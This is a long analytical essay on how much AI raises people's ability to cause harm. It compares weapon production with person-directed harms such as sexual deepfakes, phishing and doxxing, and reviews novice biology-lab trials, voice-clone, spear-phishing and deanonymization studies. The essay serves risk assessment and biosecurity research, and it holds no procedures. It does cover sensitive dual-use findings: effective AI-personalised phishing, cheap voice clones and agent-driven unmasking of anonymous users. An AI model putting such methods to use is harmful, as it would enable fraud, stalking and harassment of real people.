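Uplift, the increase in a person's success at a task that comes from using an AI system, is tenfold in both chains when measured as a ratio. Measured as the number of additional people who succeed, it is a thousand times larger for the person-directed chain, because nearly everyone who gets past the output step in that chain also finishes. In the weapon chain, most of the people the tool helps still fail in the laboratory or before they reach it.

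Adding 6.6 people could still matter a great deal. If each person succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 finishes the weapon chain rises from about 52% to more than 99.9%. For the person-directed chain, that chance was already practically 100%, so the tool changes only the number of victims.

The thousandfold gap comes entirely from the three physical probabilities. If each were 0.5, about 91 people would finish the weapon chain before the better tool arrived, and the gap would be only eightfold. So having physical steps isn't enough to make the gap large, and the argument depends on how often people fail at them. Laboratory trials can replace the invented 0.05 with a measured rate.

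In this example, once 7,290 of 10,000 people can finish the person-directed chain, later improvements can raise that number by at most about 37%. The number who can finish the weapon chain could still grow a thousandfold, from about 7.3 to 7,290, if something made all three physical steps certain to succeed. If automated laboratories ever did this, most of the newly capable people would be those who could now finish the weapon chain.

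### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

The worked example multiplies averages, which is valid only if people who succeed at one step are no more likely than others to succeed at the next. But a trained chemist is more likely than most people to succeed at several steps. Sandberg and Nelson's model accounts for this, because in it a powerful actor has a better chance at every step.

The error from multiplying the average pass rate grows with the number of steps. Across all 10,101 actors in the earlier table, the average chance of passing one step is about 10%. Applying that average to all eight steps would predict that about 0.0001 people finish, but the table's figure is 0.82, nearly all of it from the 101 stronger actors. The worked example has the same problem. If the people who can produce the weapon can also get the materials and manage the release, only the laboratory step limits how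 many finish, and about 36 of the 729 would do so rather than 0.73. The person-directed chain would still have more capable actors, but only 20 times as many.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt has a 9% chance of producing a usable output, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. Twenty attempts at a picture might take an afternoon, whereas 20 attempts at laboratory production would use up materials and time and give others more opportunities to notice, so repetition widens the gap between the chains.

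*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which models nine cyberattack scenarios, counts the number of actors separately from the number of attempts each one makes. The distinction matters for harassment too, because a tool that lets one harasser send a thousand messages instead of ten adds no capable actors but leaves the recipients worse off.

A person who can't do something may also be able to pay someone who can. The South Korean student who commissioned a sexual deepfake in 2021 did not need to know how to make one, so counting only people with the skill underestimates how many can cause this harm. Weapons work can also be divided, and a group may succeed by giving each member a step when no member could do the whole job alone. But a seller of fake pictures has many customers and needs to know little about them, while a specialist asked to help with a weapon may refuse or go to the police.

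Money can't always buy a skill quickly, either. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of moving liquid from one container to another, which biologists do in almost every procedure and learn partly by watching each other. An AI system could help a great deal with weapons work if the hard part is finding information, but its written advice will help much less if the hard part is carrying out procedures that depend on feel and years of practice.

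The example may be least realistic in its starting number. Both chains begin with 10,000 people who want to do harm, but far fewer people may want to release a pathogen than to humiliate a classmate. If only 10 people wanted to make the weapon, the better tool would raise the expected number who finish from about 0.0007 to 0.007.

Opinions differ on how many people would attempt a biological attack if they could. The essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. The rarity of attacks can't confirm this view, though it may be correct.

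The starting number of people who try can also change. A person who would never spend a week learning to edit photographs might make a fake picture if it took ten seconds. A tool that makes it that quick would then increase both the number of people who try and the share who succeed, and a calculation that keeps the starting number at 10,000 would leave out the additional people.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubts that multiplying the factors is worthwhile for cyber risk, and would find it more informative to ask experts directly what they expect. That criticism seems right for forecasting a total, since many of the inputs are uncertain and an error in any one of them carries into the answer. The multiplication is more useful for finding which factor people disagree about. Two people who disagree about the weapon chain may agree on everything except the laboratory step,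 which someone can then test.

### What people could already do without the tool

The example attributes 6,561 people to the better tool only because so few could make a usable output before. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a tool adds to what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. It compares the risk from these models with that from closed models and older technology such as web search. For seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, scams and intimate images made without consent, it finds that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk in most cases.

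The answer to their question greatly affects the result of the worked example. In the table below, the other two probabilities stay at 0.9, and only the number of people who could produce the output beforehand changes. These figures are also invented.

| Chance of a usable output before the tool | Already capable | Added when the chance rises to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 729 | 6,561 |
| 0.45 | 3,645 | 3,645 |
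| 0.8 | 6,480 | 810 |
| 0.9 | 7,290 | 0 |

In all four rows, 7,290 people end up capable, and none of them has to do any physical work. But the tool accounts for most of them in the first row and none in the last. The total is high because there is no execution step. The older methods had no execution step either, so we can't use its absence to work out how much of the total is due to AI.

A threatening message belongs near the bottom of the table, since anyone who can write could already send one. AI may let that person send more threats or write them in another language, but it hardly changes who can send one. Doxxing probably belongs in the lower half too, at least if an ordinary web search turns up the victim's address. A tool that gathers personal details could make more of a difference if they are scattered over many obscure pages.

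For sexual deepfakes, the right row depends on what counts as a usable picture. If it has to look like a real photograph, as the US definition of a digital forgery requires, few people could have made one by hand, so the tool makes many more people capable. If a crude picture is enough to humiliate someone, many people with ordinary editing software were already capable. Mahr's point that the harm doesn't depend on deceiving viewers suggests that crude pictures should be counted to some extent. Still, the Lancaster boys made about 350 images, and it is hard to imagine two 14-year-olds doing that by hand, so some of the marginal risk comes from how many victims each person can reach.

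The same test applies to the weapon chain. If chemists have already published how to make the traditional warfare agents, as Brackmann and colleagues say, then an attacker willing to use an old design always had a better than 0.09 chance of having a usable one. A design tool would then add very few people who could complete the chain, even without considering the difficulty of the laboratory work.

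Kapoor and colleagues also separate the effect of AI in general from that of openly releasing a particular model. If a closed service already makes sexual images of real people on request, an open model that does the same adds few capable actors at first. But the developer of a closed model can block a user or change the service, whereas nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open model, and users can retrain them to remove safeguards. The marginal risk of an open release may therefore increase later if closed services tighten their rules and the open model keeps working.

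### How much harm each success does

In the worked example, the person-directed chain has 1,000 times as many successes as the weapon chain, both before and after the better tool arrives. The two chains cause equal total harm if one success in the weapon chain does 1,000 times as much harm as one in the person-directed chain. If it does more, the weapon chain causes more total harm despite having far fewer capable actors.

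This break-even point depends on the other assumptions. If the same people tend to succeed at all three physical steps, so that 36 finish, it falls to 20. If only 10 people want to make the weapon, it rises to one million. Calculating it also requires measuring both harms in the same unit, but there is no agreed way to decide how many girls' anxiety attacks and loss of trust equal one death.

For some weapons, the answer would hardly depend on how we weigh deaths against fake pictures. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers a case in which AI enables an extra 10 percentage points of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%,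 which would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Few people would say that 1,000 fake pictures are as bad as one such epidemic. But it is at least a serious question whether a toxin that kills one person does more harm than sexual deepfakes of 1,000 people.

"One laboratory success" covers events of very different sizes, and an average over them can mislead. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that casualties from war and terrorism follow a power law. For biological and chemical attacks, it cites an estimate that an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about a third as likely. Attacks of a given size therefore add about three times as much to expected deaths as attacks a tenth as large. This makes the average depend mostly on the largest attack that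 an analyst considers possible, and there is the least evidence about attacks of that size.

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls expected value a simple but insufficient definition of risk. A fuller description gives the chance that losses will exceed each of several levels, and it shows that the two chains can be quite different even when their totals match. The person-directed chain produces thousands of separate harms at a fairly predictable rate, and none of them grows into a disaster that kills a million people. The weapon chain may produce nothing for decades and then cause an event that overwhelms hospitals in many countries. A school or a police force can learn from the first hundred fake pictures and respond before the next hundred, but a government may get no such practice before a pandemic.

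A larger number of capable actors is therefore a reason to expect more frequent harm, if enough of them are willing. Which tool is more dangerous also depends on how many people each tool added and how much damage each success does. Estimates for weapons are also far too uncertain for a simple ranking. Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that published estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by a factor of up to a billion. In the worked example, suppose a laboratory success did 100,000 times as much harm as a person-directed one. The weapon chain would then cause 100 times as much harm in total, but if its success rate had been overestimated by a factor of 1,000, it would cause less harm than the person-directed chain.

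## Laboratory trials of the physical step

In the worked example, the gap between the two chains came entirely from invented failure rates for physical work. Researchers have begun to measure such rates by giving people with almost no laboratory experience a goal and laboratory space to work in, and some of them also get AI. None of these studies involved making a dangerous agent, so they show how hard some of the ordinary skills are but not how hard it is to make a weapon.

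### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, a randomised controlled trial held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet, including YouTube, but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

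Three of the five tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) formed the core sequence, which models how a virologist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus cannot replicate by itself, and Active Site, the research non-profit behind the trial, writes in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that biologists generally consider it simpler to build than influenza. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods themselves and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

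| Task | Completed with AI and internet | Completed with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% (4 of 77) | 7% (5 of 76) |

The last row was the main result, and it shows no benefit from AI, but the estimate is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The team had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

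After seeing these results, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The AI group also got further with the tasks it didn't finish, leading at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and it completed the cell task about six days sooner. These results suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices a little, and probably did not make them three times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

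Analysts who multiply the success rates of separate steps may underestimate how many people would complete them all. In this trial, multiplying each group's rates for the three core tasks predicts that two or three of the 153 participants would complete all three, but nine did. Part of the difference arises because participants had to pass the cell task before they could attempt to produce the virus. Allowing for this raises the prediction to about four. The rest suggests that the same people tended to do well at several tasks, although some of it may be luck with numbers this small.

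### What the organisers supplied

Nine of 153 is about 6%, which happens to be close to the 5% that the worked example assumed for producing a weapon in a laboratory. But a real attacker would have to find much of what these participants received:

- a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials;
- DNA for the virus task, even if they had failed to assemble any themselves;
- laboratory analysis of their samples, with results within a day;
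- safety training, four hours of training in using AI, and hourly pay;
- AI models without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

Hong and colleagues excluded acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified the DNA task. Participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project, work in secret with an agent that could kill them, produce a large amount of it, or release it. The 6% is therefore not an estimate of how many novices could make a weapon, and the true figure without this support is presumably lower.

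Other conditions were harder than those a determined attacker would face. Participants had 156 hours and couldn't ask another person for help or study the techniques at home, while many attackers would have more time and perhaps a friend with a biology degree. In reflections on the trial published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a team member wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside them. For example, participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

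According to the same reflections, the trial tested only novices working alone, so it provides little evidence about whether AI would help a team of experts with a new design. Testing that would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

The five people who finished with only the internet show that a small share of novices could already complete this sequence without AI, so their success is not part of AI's marginal risk.

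### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study. Ten employees of a US government laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory before, tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The task took about three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

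On the first attempt, three of the five novices with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Even if AI made no difference, chance would put the AI group this far ahead in roughly one such study in four. After a second attempt, four of the AI group had succeeded. For the other group, the paper reports one additional success, which would make two, but gives the total as three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so even correct totals would not show what the novices could have done without that help.

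Los Alamos National Laboratory says in its own account that the findings show ways AI can raise the skills of novices. Romero-Severson and colleagues more cautiously call the results consistent with uplift, and say the study was too small to establish it. They also found the task too easy to measure uplift well, because people without AI could mostly manage it with some help, which left little room for improvement. The task in the Cambridge trial was too hard.

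The pilot revealed one way AI advice can fail at the bench. While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech. Its instructions to volunteers often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The text-only version used in the study seemed to solve this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### The same models on computer-only tasks

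A study without any bench work found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than human experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean the novices had become experts.

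A large ratio can also go with a low score. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives results for one of the sets, 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, while recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so even at a keyboard, people did not get everything they could from the models.

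The pooled laboratory estimate is still lower than the estimate for computer tasks, with an interval that ends at 2.62 where the other begins at 2.63. Better models can't explain the difference, because both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A more likely explanation is that the model's answer can be the finished work on a computer task, whereas in the laboratory somebody still has to carry it out by hand. A fake picture can also be finished work, although the study didn't test any misuse directed at a person.

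Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, also conclude that uplift so far affects mainly digital tasks, but they warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. The warning is justified because one study counted correct answers and the other counted completed procedures. Since 55% of the internet group could grow cells without AI, no AI system could have made success at that task more than 1.8 times as likely. This ceiling doesn't explain the result for the core sequence, however, which only 7% of the internet group finished, leaving plenty of room for AI to help.

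The digital effect may be fairly new. Chan and colleagues describe two earlier written exercises that found little benefit. In an OpenAI evaluation of GPT-4 with 100 participants, AI improved accuracy slightly at most. In an exercise by the think tank RAND, attack plans written with AI were not significantly more viable than plans written without it. The tasks differed from those in the 2026 study, so the results don't show a clear trend. But they suggest that a finding of little benefit can go out of date within a couple of years.

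### How much of the failure was bad advice

The trial's low success rates are good evidence for a physical bottleneck only if people failed because of the physical work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026), by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, tested this for the DNA task using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way of joining them, and they could make both choices at a computer.

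The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. However, the notebooks showed that many people had ordered both correct and incorrect pieces, then used the incorrect ones.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group who reached it |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
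| Used the correct pieces | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Thirty-one people began lab work with a plan that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but still failed. Another 17 never requested any materials. Among those with a workable plan, 41% succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate for the hands-on part "could be as high as" 41%. They add that nobody can know whether people with bad plans would have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 may also have already been more capable than the rest. If all 77 had received good advice and 41% had succeeded, about 32 would have completed the task instead of 12. That rate would be more than twice that of the internet group, in which 14 of 76 completed it.

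Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, gave a similar explanation to Hindustan Times, saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. They suggest that a trial with more advanced models could find more uplift.

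For this task, some of what looked like a physical bottleneck was probably a digital one, which better models can remove. But more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed in an equipped laboratory, on a simplified version of one of the three tasks. Producing the virus was about as difficult, since no more than 18% of either group managed it. The reanalysis shows that the physical bottleneck is smaller than the headline result suggested, but still exists.

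A new trial would be more informative than further argument about the old one, but nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The earlier trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, during which developers released several new models. The METR reflections recommend running such trials about twice a year and cite finding people who can run them, rather than money, as the main obstacle. OhmyNews' *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (2026) describes complete beginners who wore AI-guided glasses and matched an experienced researcher's results within a week, but it doesn't report the number of participants or a comparison group.

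### Can people learn the skills in weeks?

The trial lasted eight weeks, so its results also depend on how quickly people pick up tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue on behalf of SecureBio that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order, or to recognise common problems, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to different conditions, or to work out why an experiment has failed in an undocumented way, can take years.

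They argue, roughly, that the easiest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, which ordinary people can acquire. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and around 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Instructions are widely available, and many procedures tolerate mistakes. In their view, a lack of laboratory experience is therefore a weak safeguard.

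Student and graduate numbers show that many people can learn these skills, but most of those people had teachers, working laboratories and often several years. The trial is better evidence because its participants had no teacher. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. About four in five participants eventually met the standard for handling small volumes of liquid, though so few did at first that the organisers let people move on with a lower score.

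Abi Olvera argues the opposing case in an essay on tacit knowledge published by Second Thoughts. She describes biology as an apprenticeship, in which people improve by failing repeatedly under someone who knows the work. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they can transfer a liquid properly. A person working alone in a garage may not notice that a sample is contaminated, and could fail for weeks without finding out why. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits her view that people learn such work by watching others do it.

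Olvera's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. They had scientific training but lacked experience with the particular steps. This is a single case from before modern AI, and a group with better advice might have caught some of the errors. Still, it shows that people with far more money and education than the trial's participants can fail.

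The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement takes years and is a barrier for novices, and Olvera doesn't claim that basic techniques are beyond a determined student. They disagree about whether a dangerous outcome requires expert judgement or only routine competence. Hindustan Times quotes the microbiologist Michael Imperiale as saying that it takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. The article itself describes knowing what went wrong in one failed experiment and how to correct it in the next as an essential skill. The trial can't show whether an attacker would need that skill, because its participants worked with a simple virus and known methods and never had to find out whether they had made something dangerous.

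### Laboratories that do the work for the user

People may not need to learn the physical skills if somebody else's machines can do the work. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, launched a service in March 2026 that lets scientists submit a procedure in plain language and immediately get a price for running it on Ginkgo's robots. Customers don't need the physical skills themselves, but they must pay, and Ginkgo must accept their request.

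A month earlier, Ginkgo and OpenAI had reported connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. Over six months and more than 36,000 experiments, the system cut the cost of making a harmless fluorescent protein by 40% compared with the best previously published result. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that GPT-5 designed the details of the experiments and robots carried them out, while humans chose the problem and set the limits within which GPT-5 could work. Humans also improved two of the biological ingredients at about the time that GPT-5 gained internet access, so the largest jump in performance was partly due to their work. A photograph in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* shows that technicians still work among the machines.

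Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a more autonomous system called AutoDNA, built by scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A user types a request, and AI agents plan the experiment and operate the instruments. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared the ingredients, restocked supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. Turner notes that the study does not show that novices could do dangerous work with such a system, but he thinks automated laboratories can reduce the expertise users need.

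Robots have also done some of the tasks from the trial. Chan and colleagues describe a two-armed robot, directed by AI, that grew cells about as well as people do by hand, and an AI model whose instructions enabled a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA correctly in three experiments. In both cases, the skill is in the machine and the people who set it up. Olvera accepts that automation may absorb more and more tacit knowledge, but says today's systems are built for particular projects and experts must recalibrate them for each new kind of work.

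Choosing the next step in a laboratory project is still difficult for AI. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects up to a point where scientists had made a decision, and asked for the next step. The best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. These came from what each laboratory had decided, so an agent may have lost points for a different but reasonable choice. One-sentence hints improved the answers, which suggests that the models often had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it. The results come from a company's own preprint, and the projects were in drug discovery and genomics.

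AI can also improve a procedure without reducing the need for people to carry it out. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its model had made a routine DNA procedure 79 times as efficient, but human scientists still had to set up and run the experiments. Everyday use in industry laboratories looks modest. In a survey of 300 industry leaders reported by R&D World, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, and 1% saw it delivering value in the wet laboratory.

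For misuse, the important difference between a remote laboratory and a private bench is that someone else can inspect the request. An attacker who hires a laboratory avoids the physical work but has to get past the provider, which is an obstacle only if the provider checks requests. Turner notes that AutoDNA first runs its instrument instructions through a simulation, which may catch a mistake such as measuring a sample before loading it but does not assess whether the experiment is dangerous. He recommends screening each proposed experiment, restricting access and recording who authorised the work. If providers did this reliably, cheap robotic laboratories could spread without making many more people able to build a weapon. An attacker who owned the robots would avoid these checks, but would need the money and expertise to install them.

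### Chemical weapons

All the human trials described here concern biology. The chemical evidence in the review by Chan and colleagues consists of the computer run that produced a list of predicted toxic molecules, which nobody made, and demonstrations with robots. One system, ChemCrow, combined GPT-4 with specialist software and a robotic platform to plan and carry out chemical syntheses. Another, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to design and run reactions on automated equipment. Skilled researchers built and supervised both systems for legitimate chemistry.

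They show that AI can direct some chemical work when the right equipment is already in place, but not how often a novice would fail at a chemistry bench or whether AI would change that. For toxic chemicals, the claim that physical work stops most people still depends largely on the judgement of specialists such as Kosal and on the record of past weapons programmes. Active Site names chemical synthesis as one of the skills that future trials could test.

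## Experiments on people who receive the output

Output aimed at a person requires no laboratory work, but an attempt to harm someone with it can still fail. The person making it may not produce anything usable, the recipient may not believe it, or the recipient may believe it and come to no harm. Most experiments measure only one or two of these stages, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

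### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers living in the United States. They needed only two recorded answers from each speaker and a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. They played clips to 604 people recruited online. Of these, 304 heard two clips at a time and had to decide whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some of the voices might be artificial.

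| What the listener heard | How often a typical (median) listener said "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The last row shows that listeners weren't answering "same" to everything. The other 300 listeners knew that some voices were artificial and judged one clip at a time. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real recordings, when guessing would have given 50%. People listening for a fake therefore do better than chance, but not well enough to be relied on.

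In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners tended to label clones as human, and in some conditions they could not tell artificial voices from real ones. Brief training may not help. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

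So it is easy to make a clone that most listeners accept. But these listeners presumably didn't know the speakers, and the clips averaged about five seconds. A mother would know her son's voice far better than these listeners knew the speakers' voices. A longer call would also help her, since Barrington and colleagues found that people were better at telling real from artificial voices in longer clips. But she would be frightened and would not be expecting a fake. The experiment can't show whether these disadvantages would outweigh her advantages.

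A parent who believes the voice may still lose no money, because they find the request odd, ring their son back, or have no way to pay. The 83% measures how often people believed the voice, and a scam using the same clone could succeed much less often.

### Personalised phishing emails

Unlike the listening tests, experiments on spear phishing record what the recipient does. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 people recruited mostly around universities. The participants had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and learned only afterwards that the researchers were testing phishing. Roughly 25 people received each kind of email.

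| Kind of email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The advantage over ordinary scam emails is large enough to hold up despite the small sample. The tie with the human experts is less certain. With about 25 people in a group, a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. A formatting error also affected the links in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who got those emails clicked, compared with about five of the other 13, or 38%. The experts also described a research project broad enough to interest people in many fields, rather than tailoring each email to one person.

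Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of the university's training against phishing. About 10.0% of the people who were sent an AI-personalised email clicked, compared with 3.7% for generic emails written by AI and 4.1% for generic emails written by a person. A phishing researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2% of the recipients clicked. For the AI-written emails, Czybik and colleagues used models that they could run on their own hardware, and they expect stronger models to do better.

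They conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this comparison is not quite fair. The AI could personalise emails only for employees about whom it found public information. Those without any made up most of the generic groups, and they clicked less often. The fairer comparison is among people with similar amounts of public information:

| Public information about the recipient | AI-personalised | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
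|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not tested | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Averaged over the first three rows, personalisation raised the click rate by about half compared with the AI's generic email, and roughly doubled it compared with the human-written one. These averages are still rough, because each generic email went to only about 100 people in each of those rows. Personalisation had surprisingly little effect on people with a lot of information online. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and stray from them, so the emails mentioned fewer concrete details.

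The gap between 54% in one study and 10% in the other probably has more to do with the recipients than with the emails. Heiding's participants had signed up to receive messages and had told the researchers their field of work, which made it easier to find the right person online. The university staff had received a warning, training material and instructions not to click on suspicious links at least a week earlier. But the university let the test emails bypass its spam filter. Given these conditions, neither figure is a good estimate of what a criminal would achieve.

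Both studies found a large saving in labour. In the university experiment, each email cost about three cents and took about 45 seconds of computing. When Heiding and colleagues did the same research and writing by hand for four targets, they spent more than half an hour on each target. Someone who could already write a convincing personal email can now write thousands. The systems may also help people who couldn't write one before, but neither study tested this, because security researchers built and ran both systems.

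In both experiments the link led to a harmless page with a survey or training material. In a real attack, a click alone would not give the attacker money or a password, and Czybik and colleagues point out that a stolen password is not enough to get into a service that also requires a second proof of identity. If one in five people who clicked went on to lose something (an invented figure), a 10% click rate would mean losses for 2% of recipients.

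How much this limits an attacker depends on whom they want to harm. If each recipient has a 10% chance of clicking and acts independently, a fraudster who will accept any victim has an 88% chance of getting at least one click from 20 emails. Someone who wants to deceive one particular colleague has a 10% chance with each email, and a second attempt may make the colleague suspicious.

Some studies ask people to rate emails instead of measuring whether they click. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than phishing emails from an archive of real attacks. Among the 35 AI-written emails, the more personal ones tended to seem less suspicious. This helps explain why personalisation works, but an email that looks harmless to a volunteer reading carefully may still go unopened in a busy inbox.

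### Identifying anonymous writers

To expose an anonymous critic, an abuser first has to find out who the critic is. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public profiles linked to their pages on the professional network LinkedIn. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent to work out who each user was. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for almost all of the rest. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

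These users were much easier to identify than most anonymous writers, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. People who link their forum account to their real name are not trying to hide, and may write freely about their jobs and cities. In two smaller tests on Reddit users, the agents identified 25% to 52% of them, and 72% to 90% of the names they gave were right. The researchers also tested 33 scientists whose interviews the AI company Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. They judged that the agent had identified nine and got two wrong, but could not fully verify this.

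In a further experiment, a different system received a LinkedIn profile and had to find the same person's Hacker News account, as a stalker who already knows the victim might do. The task got harder as the number of candidate accounts grew. At a setting where 90% of its answers were right, the system found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% among a million. The right account was always among the candidates, whereas a stalker would not know whether the victim had a Hacker News account.

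How much people write matters even more. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and used the system to match them, again at 90% accuracy. It matched 3% of the people who mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48% of those who mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts rarely and keeps their accounts to separate subjects is still fairly hard to identify.

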